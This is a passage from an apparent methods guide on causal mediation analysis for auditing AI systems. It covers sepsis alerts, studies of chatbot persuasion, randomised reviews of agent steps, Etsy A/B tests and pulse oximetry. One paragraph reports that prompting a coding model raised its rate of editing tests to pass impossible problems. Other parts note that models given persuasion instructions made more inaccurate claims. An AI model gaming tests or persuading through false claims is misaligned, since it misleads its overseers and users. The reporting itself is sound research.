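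The auditor can look for this leak by comparing how many unscheduled checks nurses make in the arm with only messages and the arm with neither component. If nurses make more checks in the messages-only arm, she can instead compare the arms with and without messages on wards that already have the display. As long as the display has already made staff as vigilant as they will get, the messages can't make them more vigilant, and the difference is still 0.28 points. But each of those arms would need about 180,000 patients.

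When only one component of a treatment leaks into the other's pathway, the other component's effect is still meaningful, but it is incomplete. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings*, discuss intensive treatment for high blood pressure, which may injure the kidneys but also keeps patients alive longer, giving them more time to develop a kidney injury. They split the treatment into a component that acts on receptors in the kidneys and a component that does everything else. The second component is supposed to affect kidney injury only by keeping people alive, but lower blood pressure can also deprive the kidneys of blood. The effect of the kidney component still shows what patients would gain from a version of the treatment without it, but no longer includes all the ways the treatment directly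 harms the kidneys. Similarly, if messages leak into vigilance but the display has no effect on antibiotics, the display's effect comes entirely from vigilance, but it leaves out the effect of the vigilance that the messages create.

Chen and Lin compare separable effects with natural and interventional ones. They show that if neither component leaks for any patient, the separable effect equals the natural effect and passes Miles's test. On the ward with frail and robust patients, for example, a trial that switched on only the display would correctly find no change in mortality, whereas the interventional effect was 1 point. But a trial can check for leaks only on average. If leaks help some patients and harm others, they may cancel out in the averages, and the separable effect can then fail Miles's test. The assumption that there are no leaks for any individual cannot be tested, and Chen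 and Lin consider it stronger than the one Pearl needs for natural effects.

They also show that splitting the treatment doesn't get rid of a recanting witness. Good prenatal care, for instance, leads some women to stop smoking, which affects the risk of premature birth both directly and through pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. We could split prenatal care into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia and everything else, but no combination of these components would isolate the effect through pre-eclampsia.

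Chen and Lin conclude that researchers face a trade-off between testable assumptions and a clear claim about the mediator. Separable effects are often the better choice for an auditor. A vendor can remove a display but not vigilance, so the buyer usually needs to know the effect of the display.

### Simpler designs

If a hospital can't run all four arms or divide the software cleanly, the auditor can use a design that holds one thing fixed.

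| Design | What the auditor compares | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Announced silent running | Software that staff know is scoring patients but that sends no messages, and the full alert | Staff's knowledge that software is watching |
| Sham advice | Messages about patients picked at random, and real messages | The number of interruptions |
| Information without a recommendation | A summary of the patient's results, and the same summary with advice to give antibiotics | The facts on the screen |
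| Encouragement | Shifts that get reminders to look in on patients, and shifts that do not | The software |
| Separately randomised mediator | The alert on and off, with vigilant nurses assigned by lottery | Each patient's chance of having vigilant staff |

Silent running can be secret or announced. If it's secret, it provides the reference condition, as in the pathway statement. If the hospital announces it, the difference from the secret version measures the effect of the software's visible presence, and the difference from the full alert measures what the messages add. But the effect of the announcement may fade. After a month without a message, nurses may assume that the software is broken or that nobody is at risk. The software will also sometimes identify a dying patient without alerting anyone. The hospital therefore needs a rule for when to send an alert anyway, but each such alert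 makes the two arms more alike.

Sham advice tests whether the content of the messages matters. If random messages save as many lives as real ones, the software may help only by reminding staff to look at patients. But false warnings can take a nurse away from a patient who needs care, which would be hard to justify on a real ward. It would be safer to use simulated patients, or vague messages such as "please review your patients". Staff are also likely to notice that random warnings are usually wrong. Once they stop trusting the system, the sham and real arms differ in trust as well as content.

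*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test a recommendation separately from the information behind it. In 12 simulated emergency cases, 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a summary of the patient's information in others, and a summary with a recommendation in the rest. They made correct decisions more often with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, the improvement was not statistically significant.

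Testing the recommendation's effect requires comparing the two kinds of AI support with each other, and the difference between them was not significant either. With only 35 clinicians, the experiment provides little evidence about what the recommendation added. The recommendation also appeared at the end of each case and often prompted clinicians to reconsider their decision, so a plain reminder to think again might have had some of the same effect.

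An encouragement design changes the mediator indirectly. The hospital reminds staff on randomly chosen shifts to check on patients more often. Suppose that, on wards without the alert, this raises the share of patients under vigilant staff from 20% to 30%, and mortality falls from 11.4% to 11.1%. Dividing the 0.3-point fall by the 10% of patients whose care changed gives a 3-point reduction in mortality among those patients. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) treats random encouragement as an instrumental variable, meaning that it shifts the mediator and affects the outcome in no other way. That condition fails if the reminder also leads nurses to ask for antibiotics sooner. The estimate also applies only to patients of nurses who respond to reminders, and these may not be the same nurses who respond to a new alert. Studies often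 have fewer kinds of encouragement than treatments to distinguish, and a single reminder can't separate the effect of vigilance from the effect of fluids.

Randomising the mediator directly avoids some of these problems, although it reveals only controlled effects, not natural ones. Assigned vigilance may also differ from ordinary vigilance. A nurse told to check bed 4 every hour might do so without the suspicion that would have made her look closely.

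In 2013, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed a crossover design that avoids the cross-world assumption. Each participant first goes through one condition, and the researcher records the mediator. The participant then goes through the other condition with the mediator set to the recorded value. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests adapting this design to surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, such as two political candidates. The design works only if the first round doesn't influence the second. Interviewing people again weeks later makes that more plausible, but it costs more. The design would suit a study in which clinicians judge the same simulated case twice, but not a trial in which the outcome is death.

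### Which channels make chatbots persuasive?

Researchers who study persuasion by language models can run much larger experiments of this kind, because conversations cost little and researchers can measure a change of opinion within minutes. If a developer builds a chatbot to correct false beliefs by presenting evidence, the evidence is the designed pathway. Possible side channels include trust in a machine that seems neutral, the pleasure of a friendly conversation and the length of the replies.

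Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to remove these channels one at a time. They recruited 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory in their own words and rated their confidence in a summary of it from 0 to 100. They rated their confidence again after a conversation with GPT-4. The researchers randomly varied what the model did or what participants were told about it.

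| Arm | What changed | Participants | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the model argues against the theory with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model's instructions are to inform, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model's replies are about half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
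| Adversarial | Participants are told that the conversation is a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| No Facts | The model must persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |

Two other arms changed how the researchers measured belief, and belief again fell about as much as in the baseline, by 10.3 and 13.3 points. Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. An earlier preprint of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, had reported no effect in that arm. The 2026 version reports a small one, but some of it may not be persuasion, because in a second experiment participants who talked to a model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

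The experiment is good evidence that facts matter, but the No Facts instruction also changed the style of persuasion in other ways. When another model rated the conversations, the No Facts arm scored 1.8 standard deviations higher than the baseline on stories, metaphors and examples. It also appealed more to empathy and to the harm that conspiracy theories do. If believers find stories irritating, for example, part of the 7-point difference is due to the added stories.

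The evidence that the other channels don't matter is weaker. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, so it could easily have missed a channel responsible for a quarter of the effect. Removing one ingredient at a time also measures only what Weinberger calls a necessary effect. If a neutral image and a friendly tone can each make up for the loss of the other, removing either one changes little, even though removing both might change a great deal. Only a factorial design, which also removes ingredients in combination, would detect this.

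The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested how much the effect depends on back-and-forth conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's theory. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message retained 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a range from 58% to 101%. So most of the effect doesn't depend on back-and-forth, although the dialogue may add something.

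Tailoring may matter more than the chance to reply. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 472 and 1,042 participants. Some participants discussed their theory with a model, some read a fixed list of the known facts and some talked to a model about something else. The dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than the unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list. The list therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation. Since a single tailored message worked well in the other study, the list probably had little effect because it did not address each person's own reasons, rather than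 because people could not reply to it. But the studies covered different theories, and the list may also have contained less argument.

These experiments also suggest that a model can persuade without many facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much remained unknown, asked questions and referred people to credible sources. Belief still fell by about the same amount as in the Kirk experiment, where the model had more facts. "Facts" may therefore be too narrow a name for the channel, and "reasons" might be better.

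### Facts, claims and truth

In a much larger study of political opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the patient listening style of "deep canvassing", shifted opinions less than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

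The study also contains a small factorial experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods on two models. One method trained the model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. Each model ran with neither method, with one or with both. Choosing replies added 2.3 points and imitation added 0.3, which was not significant. The two methods showed no significant interaction, so it is reasonable to add their effects here, unlike on the sepsis ward.

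Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so the message retained 66% to 71% of a conversation's effect. This is compatible with the finding that a single message retained 79% of a conversation's effect on conspiracy beliefs, because the range for that estimate was 58% to 101%. One of the two studies also tailored its messages to each reader, which may explain some of the difference.

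To explain their results, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. However, they randomised the instructions and the training, and only measured the number of claims. This mediator has the same problem as vigilance on an undivided ward, because an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised.

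A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to controlling the channel. Across 18,978 conversations, AI models competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models beat debaters who had practised against them by 4.1 points. In another arm, the researchers made the models write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as debaters did. The advantage disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

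The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this is why the models lost their advantage. Participants' ratings fit that explanation. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. But the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies, and they made the models seem 7.5 points more human. The experiment shows that writing a lot quickly makes a model more persuasive, but showing that the claims are responsible would require a comparison with equally long and fast replies that contain fewer claims.

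This result is also compatible with the Concise arm of the conspiracy study, where shorter replies did not detectably reduce the effect. That arm cut the number of claims by only a third, and it could not have reliably detected a loss of less than about half the effect. The limits on length and speed cut the number of claims by two-thirds and reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points, or somewhat less than a third.

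A developer who says its chatbot persuades by informing people should worry about whether the chatbot's claims are true. In the 2025 study, telling a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. If the pathway statement is "accurate evidence → better-informed opinion", persuasion through false claims is a side channel.

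The 2025 study tried to test this by telling one model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The instruction barely changed the mediator, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of false claims. An auditor should check that a manipulation changed the mediator before drawing conclusions from a null result.

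An experimenter should check how long an effect lasts before paying for a study that divides it into channels. When the researchers contacted participants from the 2026 study again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Dividing the remaining 1.9 points into channels would require a very large sample.

### Randomising steps within an agent's run

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as looking up a customer, checking an order and cancelling it. A company may have a person or a stronger model review some of these steps. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomise reviews within each run to find out where they help, because randomising whole runs would show only whether reviewing helps overall. Whenever the agent proposes an action of a kind chosen in advance, the experimenter decides at random whether to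 have it reviewed, and the agent then carries on.

They call the effect of a single intervention a blip. Let *H*ₜ be everything recorded up to step *t*, and let *Y*ₜ(1; *π*) be the final outcome if the step is reviewed and the later steps follow a rule *π*. *Y*ₜ(0; *π*) is the outcome if the step is not reviewed. The blip for a history *h* is

*b*(*h*; *π*) = E[*Y*ₜ(1; *π*) − *Y*ₜ(0; *π*) | *H*ₜ = *h*]

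The rule matters because a later review may catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate two blips, one with later reviews still decided by coin flips and one with no later reviews. They also estimate a policy gain, which compares a rule such as "review every cancellation" with never reviewing. The gain is not simply the sum of the blips, because each review can change which steps the agent takes next and the benefits of reviews can overlap, as with antibiotics and vigilance.

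The coin flips alone are enough to estimate the blip with random later reviews. Estimating the other two quantities also requires a statistical model of how the blips vary, because few runs follow a particular rule from start to finish. To check the model, Sawarni and colleagues ran nine rules directly, with 456 runs each, in a simulated shop where the agent was GPT-5 nano. The direct estimate fell within the model's confidence interval for eight of the nine rules.

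Averages over broad groups of steps often hid useful detail. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing all of GPT-5 nano's steps involving time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points, but the confidence interval included zero. Reviewing only the steps that turned a date into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some apparent effects could be due to chance. They recommend confirming promising effects in a new trial.

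The method can also find the steps at which an agent is easiest to mislead. In a test with programming problems, some of them impossible to solve honestly, the experimenters randomly gave the model Qwen3.5 Flash either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the chance of a violation by 3.3 percentage points when given after the first failed attempt, and by 9.4 points when given after the fifth, with one attempt left. It also had more effect when the program was passing at least 80% of the tests than when it was passing fewer than half.

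A blip includes all the effects of an intervention, so it shows at which step reviewing matters but not through which channel. A review may help because the reviewer corrects a bad action, which is presumably what the company intended. It may also help because the agent notices it is being checked and takes more care over its next steps, much as nurses do when they know that software is monitoring them. An auditor could separate these channels by adding a third option to the random assignment, a sham review that always approves the action. Comparing sham reviews with no review would show the effect of being checked, and comparing real reviews with sham ones would show what the reviewer's corrections add.

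## Estimating the split from A/B tests and deployment records

An auditor often arrives after the experiment is over. The company has already switched the whole system on for half its users, or for everybody from a certain date, and has kept records of what followed. Nobody ran the messages without the display, so the results don't show the split directly. The auditor can still estimate it in five steps:

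1. Model the mediator, to find how much the system changed it.
2. Model the outcome, to find how it varies with the system and the mediator together.
3. Combine the two models into an effect through the mediator and an effect by all other routes.
4. Attach a confidence interval to each effect.
5. Test how far the answer moves if the assumptions are wrong.

Randomising the system prevents confounding only in the first step. The second step compares people whose mediators differ for reasons nobody controlled, so it relies on sequential ignorability, the assumption that the mediator is as good as random within each arm.

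### Two regressions

Let *T* be 1 if the system is on and 0 if it is off, *M* the mediator and *Y* the outcome. The simplest version of the method fits two linear equations:

- *M* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*T* + error
- *Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*TM* + error

Here *a*₁ is the change that the system makes to the mediator. The coefficient *b*₂ is the difference in outcome that goes with one more unit of the mediator while the system is off, and *b*₃ is how much that difference changes when the system is on. The effects are

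- through the mediator: *a*₁(*b*₂ + *b*₃*t*)
- by other routes: *b*₁ + *b*₃(*a*₀ + *a*₁*t*)

where *t* is 0 or 1, depending on whether the rest is held as it was without the system or as it is with it.

In the invented hospital, the mediator is vigilance, and we measure mortality in percentage points. The first equation has *a*₀ = 0.20 and *a*₁ = 0.40. The second has *b*₀ = 12, *b*₁ = −0.4, *b*₂ = −3 and *b*₃ = 0.2. The effect through vigilance, with the alert running, is 0.40 × (−3 + 0.2) = −1.12 points. The effect by other routes, with vigilance held at its level without the alert, is −0.4 + 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.36 points. These are the natural effects we found earlier, and they sum to the total effect of −1.48 points.

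The second figure measures the effect of the designed pathway only because this hospital has just two routes. On a real ward, "other routes" would include fluids and everything else the auditor didn't measure. She could put early antibiotics in the equations instead, and the remainder would contain all the side channels.

The effect through the mediator is a product of estimates, so its uncertainty depends on all of them. If *b*₃ is zero and the two estimates are independent, the effect's squared standard error is roughly *b*₂² × SE(*a*₁)² + *a*₁² × SE(*b*₂)². Analysts more often use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of patients from the records, with replacement, refit both equations, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting effect estimates form the confidence interval. If the hospital switched the alert on for whole wards, analysts should resample wards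 instead of patients.

Such an interval allows for chance but not for a hidden common cause. If something unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome, the error terms of the two equations are correlated. Call the correlation *ρ*, and the standard deviations of the two errors *σ*<sub>M</sub> and *σ*<sub>Y</sub>. Within one arm, the regression then finds

apparent effect of the mediator on the outcome = true effect + *ρσ*<sub>Y</sub>/*σ*<sub>M</sub>

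Imai and colleagues' sensitivity analysis recalculates the effects for a range of values of *ρ*. In the invented hospital, the outcome is death, so a negative effect means that vigilance saves lives. Its apparent effect is −2.8 points when the alert is running, but a *ρ* of only −0.05 would produce that figure if the true effect were zero. A correlation that small is hard to rule out, because whether a given patient dies depends so much on chance that even a strong common cause produces a small correlation. On the imaginary ward where survival depended only on whether the shift had enough doctors, *ρ* was −0.04, and vigilance seemed to lower the death rate by 2.5 points.

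### Etsy's recommendation test

Regressions of this kind go back to a 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, brought them to online shops. Their employer, the marketplace Etsy, had tested a new version of the module that recommends products. Users with the new version clicked on recommendations 28.3% more often. But they clicked on ordinary search results 1.4% less often, and conversion, the share of users who bought something, rose by only 0.22%. That rise was not statistically significant. (These are percentages of the old version's figures, not percentage points.)

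Yin and Hong suspected that better recommendations led directly to purchases but also drew people away from search, another source of purchases. They used search clicks as the mediator and obtained the following split. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors and p-value.

| Effect on conversion | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.22% | −0.26% to 0.70% |
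| By other routes, with search clicks as under the old version | +0.50% | 0.03% to 0.97% |
| Through fewer search clicks, with the new version running | −0.28% | −0.36% to −0.19% |

Reversing *t* hardly changes the figures, which become 0.49% and −0.27%. Etsy launched the new module and decided to improve search next. The results for the value of sales were less encouraging, with an insignificant gain of 0.17% by other routes and a loss of 0.42% through search.

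The loss through search has the narrowest interval in the table, but it depends most on an assumption that the test can't check. People who come to the site to buy something probably search more and buy more, whatever the shop recommends. The regression would then exaggerate how much a lost click reduces purchases. It would also exaggerate the gain by other routes by the same amount, because the two have to add up to the total. If the true effect of a lost click is half the regression's estimate, the loss is 0.14% and the gain is 0.36%, which is no longer significant. The gain would become insignificant even if the regression exaggerated the effect of a lost click by only about a tenth.

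Another difficulty is that a purchase can reduce clicks, rather than the other way round, because a shopper who finds what she wants among the recommendations buys it and stops searching. Yin and Hong's model excludes causal cycles.

The model also assumes that all relationships are linear, including those with variables that Etsy didn't record, so each search click adds the same amount to the chance of a purchase, whether it is a person's first or fiftieth. If the new module mostly removed the last clicks of long, fruitless searches, the loss in purchases would be smaller than an estimate based on the average click.

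Yin and Hong extend sequential ignorability to a site with hundreds of pages. They assume that each mediator is as good as random, given the version of the module and everything earlier in the chain. They had little information to make this more plausible, because many people buy on Etsy without an account. Their claim that the two regressions still give the right split when other mediators go unrecorded seems too strong. Suppose the new module changes how long people stay on the site, and longer visits lead to both more searching and more buying. Yin and Hong accept that the errors of the two equations are correlated in such cases, but this correlation is *ρ*, which biases *b*₂ whether the unrecorded variable precedes the module or results from it.

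In a second test, Etsy changed the paid listings that appear among search results. Clicks on them rose by 9.0%, clicks on unpaid results fell by 0.8%, and conversion fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. The regressions again showed a statistically significant loss through search, of 0.23%. The second test only weakly confirms the first, because keen shoppers would bias both in the same direction.

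Some side channels allow a more direct check. Wong and Creux (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, imagine a shop that shows a greater variety of products and finds that sales fall. Customers may dislike the variety, or the new code may make the page slow, which would not affect people on desktop computers. The shop can check whether sales fell on desktop computers too. Wong and Creux, who work at Airbnb, are building software that lets AI agents run mediation analyses and other causal analyses of experiments. They warn that an agent may write code that returns a correlation instead of a causal effect. Automating the analysis also makes it easy to try dozens of mediators and report the one that gives the most appealing explanation, so the pathway statement should name the mediators beforehand.

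### A ratio check on a sepsis alert

Sometimes an auditor has no individual records, only a published change in the mediator and a published change in the outcome. She can still check whether the first could have produced the second. If a mediator carried the whole effect, then

total effect = extra share of patients reached × average benefit to each of them

Dividing the total effect by the extra share gives the benefit that each of these patients would need.

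COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that warns emergency nurses about patients at risk of sepsis. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients seen at two San Diego emergency departments before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 seen in the five months after. (This is the before-and-after study that Taj and colleagues reviewed.) A statistical model forecast that 11.4% of the later patients would have died in hospital without the alert, and 9.5% did. Compliance with the sepsis bundle, a checklist of lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids, was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4% without the alert.

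About 58 more patients than expected received the full bundle, and 22 more than expected survived. The bundle could explain all 22 extra survivors only if it saved more than a third of those 58 patients.

| | Fall in mortality | Rise in compliance | Required fall in each extra compliant patient's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 1.9 points | 5.0 points | 38 points |
| Ends of the intervals most favourable to the bundle | 0.3 | 8.0 | 4 |
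| Ends least favourable to it | 3.5 | 2.4 | 146 |

If the bundle were the sole route, the best estimates would imply that the extra compliant patients had been at least three times as likely to die as the average septic patient, because a patient's risk can't fall by more than its starting value. At the favourable ends of both intervals, their risk would need to fall only from 11.4% to about 7.6%, so the data don't exclude this explanation. Taking both favourable ends at once is generous, though. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a 95% interval for the required fall starts at about 6 points.

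Even 4 to 6 points may be a lot to expect. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* examines patients who received antibiotics within six hours. In its fully adjusted model, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death in septic shock and a non-significant 3% in sepsis without shock. For a patient with an 11.4% risk of death, treatment an hour earlier would then lower that risk by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The rest of the bundle may add to this. The study also gives reason for caution about the second step of the method, because the association between delay and death changed in size, significance and even direction when the researchers changed the covariates and the patients they included.

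A ratio of 38 points has at least three possible explanations. One is that other channels contributed. Boussina and colleagues speculate that the alert made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The hospital also spent six months preparing for the launch, with surveys and teaching sessions for nurses, and kept giving them feedback afterwards. Any of this could have improved care in ways the bundle doesn't record.

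Compliance may also be too coarse a mediator. A patient who gets antibiotics after ten minutes counts the same as one who gets them just before the three-hour limit, so treatment could become much faster without any change in compliance. The share of patients who received antibiotics in time rose by only 1.8 percentage points, from a forecast 82.8% to 84.6%. If these additional patients accounted for all the extra survivors, their risk of death would have had to fall by 106 percentage points, which is impossible. If antibiotics were responsible, they must have helped mainly because patients who would have received them within the limit anyway got them sooner.

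Finally, the estimated fall in mortality may be too large. Before the launch 10.3% of septic patients died, and the raw fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Some rise is plausible, since the five months included a winter, but the study had no comparison hospital to confirm it. The departments also recorded more septic patients after the launch, 7.9 a day compared with 7.2 before. The study counted patients as septic partly on the basis of blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to order both. If all the additional patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, they alone would have lowered mortality by about 1 point. However, this is less likely because patients before and after the launch were about equally ill by the recorded measures.

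The ratio check can also be applied to an earlier step. COMPOSER sent about 235 alerts a month, and in earlier work only 20% of alerts at the same sensitivity had been correct. At that rate, the alerts would have reached roughly 225 septic patients. If all 22 extra survivors were among them, the alert cut their risk of death by about 10 percentage points, nearly all of the average patient's risk. Using the lower end of the mortality interval, the reduction is only 1.5 points.

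COMPOSER's 17% relative reduction is close to the 19% that *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found by pooling 18 studies of sepsis alerts. That is reassuring only to the extent that the other studies don't share COMPOSER's weaknesses. An overestimate of the total effect probably explains at least part of the puzzle, because an effect near the lower end of the interval would remove most of it. No simple account fits the results by site, since compliance rose in both departments but mortality fell significantly in only one.

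### Comparing confirmed with unconfirmed alerts

Boussina and colleagues offer further evidence for the designed pathway. When nurses answered the alert with "will notify MD immediately", patients received antibiotics 20.0 hours sooner than when nurses left the chart without answering. But the difference was nearly as large, 19.2 hours, when nurses answered that treatment was already in progress. The alert can't have caused treatment that had already begun, so most of the 20 hours probably reflects which patients looked septic to the nurses, not what the nurses did about the alert. Taj and colleagues overlook the 19.2-hour figure when they state that only alerts answered with a promise to notify a doctor were associated with faster antibiotics.

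The five-hospital study of TREWS, another machine-learning alert for sepsis, has the same weakness. It found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The alert was running for everyone in that comparison, so the study can't show the alert's overall effect. It also doesn't hold any other pathway fixed, because prompt confirmation is associated with better staffing and clearer diagnoses.

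The error can be large. If clinicians in the imaginary ward with too few doctors on some shifts promptly confirmed 80% of alerts on well-staffed shifts and 40% on the others, confirmation would seem to save 2.5 points, just as vigilance did, even if it had no effect on anyone.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, produced a gap of this kind from real records without any alert. They took septic patients from two health systems and gave each an imaginary alert at a random time after arrival. They put a random 60% of the patients who by that time had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L into the "study" arm, and everybody else into the "control" arm. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. In-hospital mortality was 3.3% in the study arm and 6.4% in the control arm in one system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the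 other. Adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, severity and lactate level didn't remove the difference, which disappeared only when they adjusted for whether the patient had had the test at all.

This shows that such a comparison can indicate a benefit where there is none. It doesn't show that TREWS had no benefit, because Nemati and colleagues chose the rule that assigned patients to arms, and real clinicians may confirm alerts for other reasons. The TREWS researchers replied that the critique relies on unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians respond to alerts. The critics had interests of their own, since four of the five also worked on the COMPOSER study and two had co-founded a start-up.

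A sound comparison has to include every patient the software flags, whether or not anyone confirms the alert. A trial described by Critical Care Reviews made this possible for a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert by running the same algorithm silently on the control wards. The trial's planners calculated that it needed 65,250 patients.

### Records with several mediators

Sometimes nobody can randomise even the first cause. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, tend to read too high on dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this error affects Black patients' chances of being put on a ventilator and their time on it. The study used 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States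 and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston.

Race may affect ventilation by many routes, so Zhang and colleagues divided the mediators into two groups. One group, *V*, contains the oxygen measurements. The other, *W*, contains further measurements made after admission, such as temperature and breathing rate, which may themselves affect oxygen. The effect they wanted is the difference between Black patients' expected outcome and a hypothetical one, in which the oxygen measurements alone are distributed as they would be in white patients with the same *W*. With *Z* for age, sex and earlier illness, the hypothetical outcome is

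sum over *z*, *w* and *v* of E[*Y* | Black, *w*, *v*, *z*] × P(*v* | white, *w*, *z*) × P(*w* | Black, *z*) × P(*z*)

This is the mediation formula with one more layer. In their graph, race has its own arrow to the oxygen measurements, so no variable is a recanting witness.

They estimated the formula with flexible machine-learning models instead of linear ones. Their doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with weights that make one group of patients resemble another. Its error depends on the product of the two parts' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. The weights should average 1, and dividing them by their actual average made the results much more stable in simulations.

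| Effect through the oxygen measurements, Black compared with white patients | Hospitals across the US | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of first ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The measurements thus seem to have had little effect on who was ventilated and a larger effect on how long ventilation lasted. Leaving out *W*, as some earlier work had done, changed the size of the estimates and could reverse their direction.

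These results don't yet establish that the oximeter caused the extra hours. Zhang and colleagues include in *V* the oximeter's reading, the true oxygen level from a blood sample, and the difference between them, so the estimated effect includes any real difference in oxygen between Black and white patients. The data also cover only patients who had a blood sample within five minutes of an oximeter reading, and doctors may be more likely to order one when they distrust the reading. The narrow intervals account only for chance variation. If *V* and *W* have an unrecorded common cause, such as a lung condition, the effect isn't identifiable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

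### Why teams of AI agents can be less safe

Software experiments make it easy to randomise the whole system many times, but the experimenter still can't always control the mediators. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. One agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer of the septic patients than the single agent's did.

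Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that responsibility had become diffuse, with each coder finishing its own part and none checking the whole. One remedy was to appoint a coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The designed pathway was that the lead would test the complete program, discover that it missed patients, and fix it. Another remedy was a document in which the manager set out safety requirements for everybody.

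To measure the pathway, they regressed the share of septic patients caught on the type of team and the model. They then added three yes-or-no mediators for whether any agent tested the program, whether any discovered harm, and whether any tried to fix it. The amount a team's coefficient shrinks is the estimated effect through the mediators. In linear models without an interaction, this gives the same answer as multiplying *a*₁ by *b*₂. They repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles, where safety meant recommending less misinformation. The two analyses used 1,054 and 1,079 runs.

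| Gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Sepsis: total | Sepsis: through the mediators | News: total | News: through the mediators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 20.2 (10.8 to 29.5) | 12.4 | 2.0 (0.3 to 4.4) |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 9.3 (1.5 to 19.0) | 4.3 | 0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7) |
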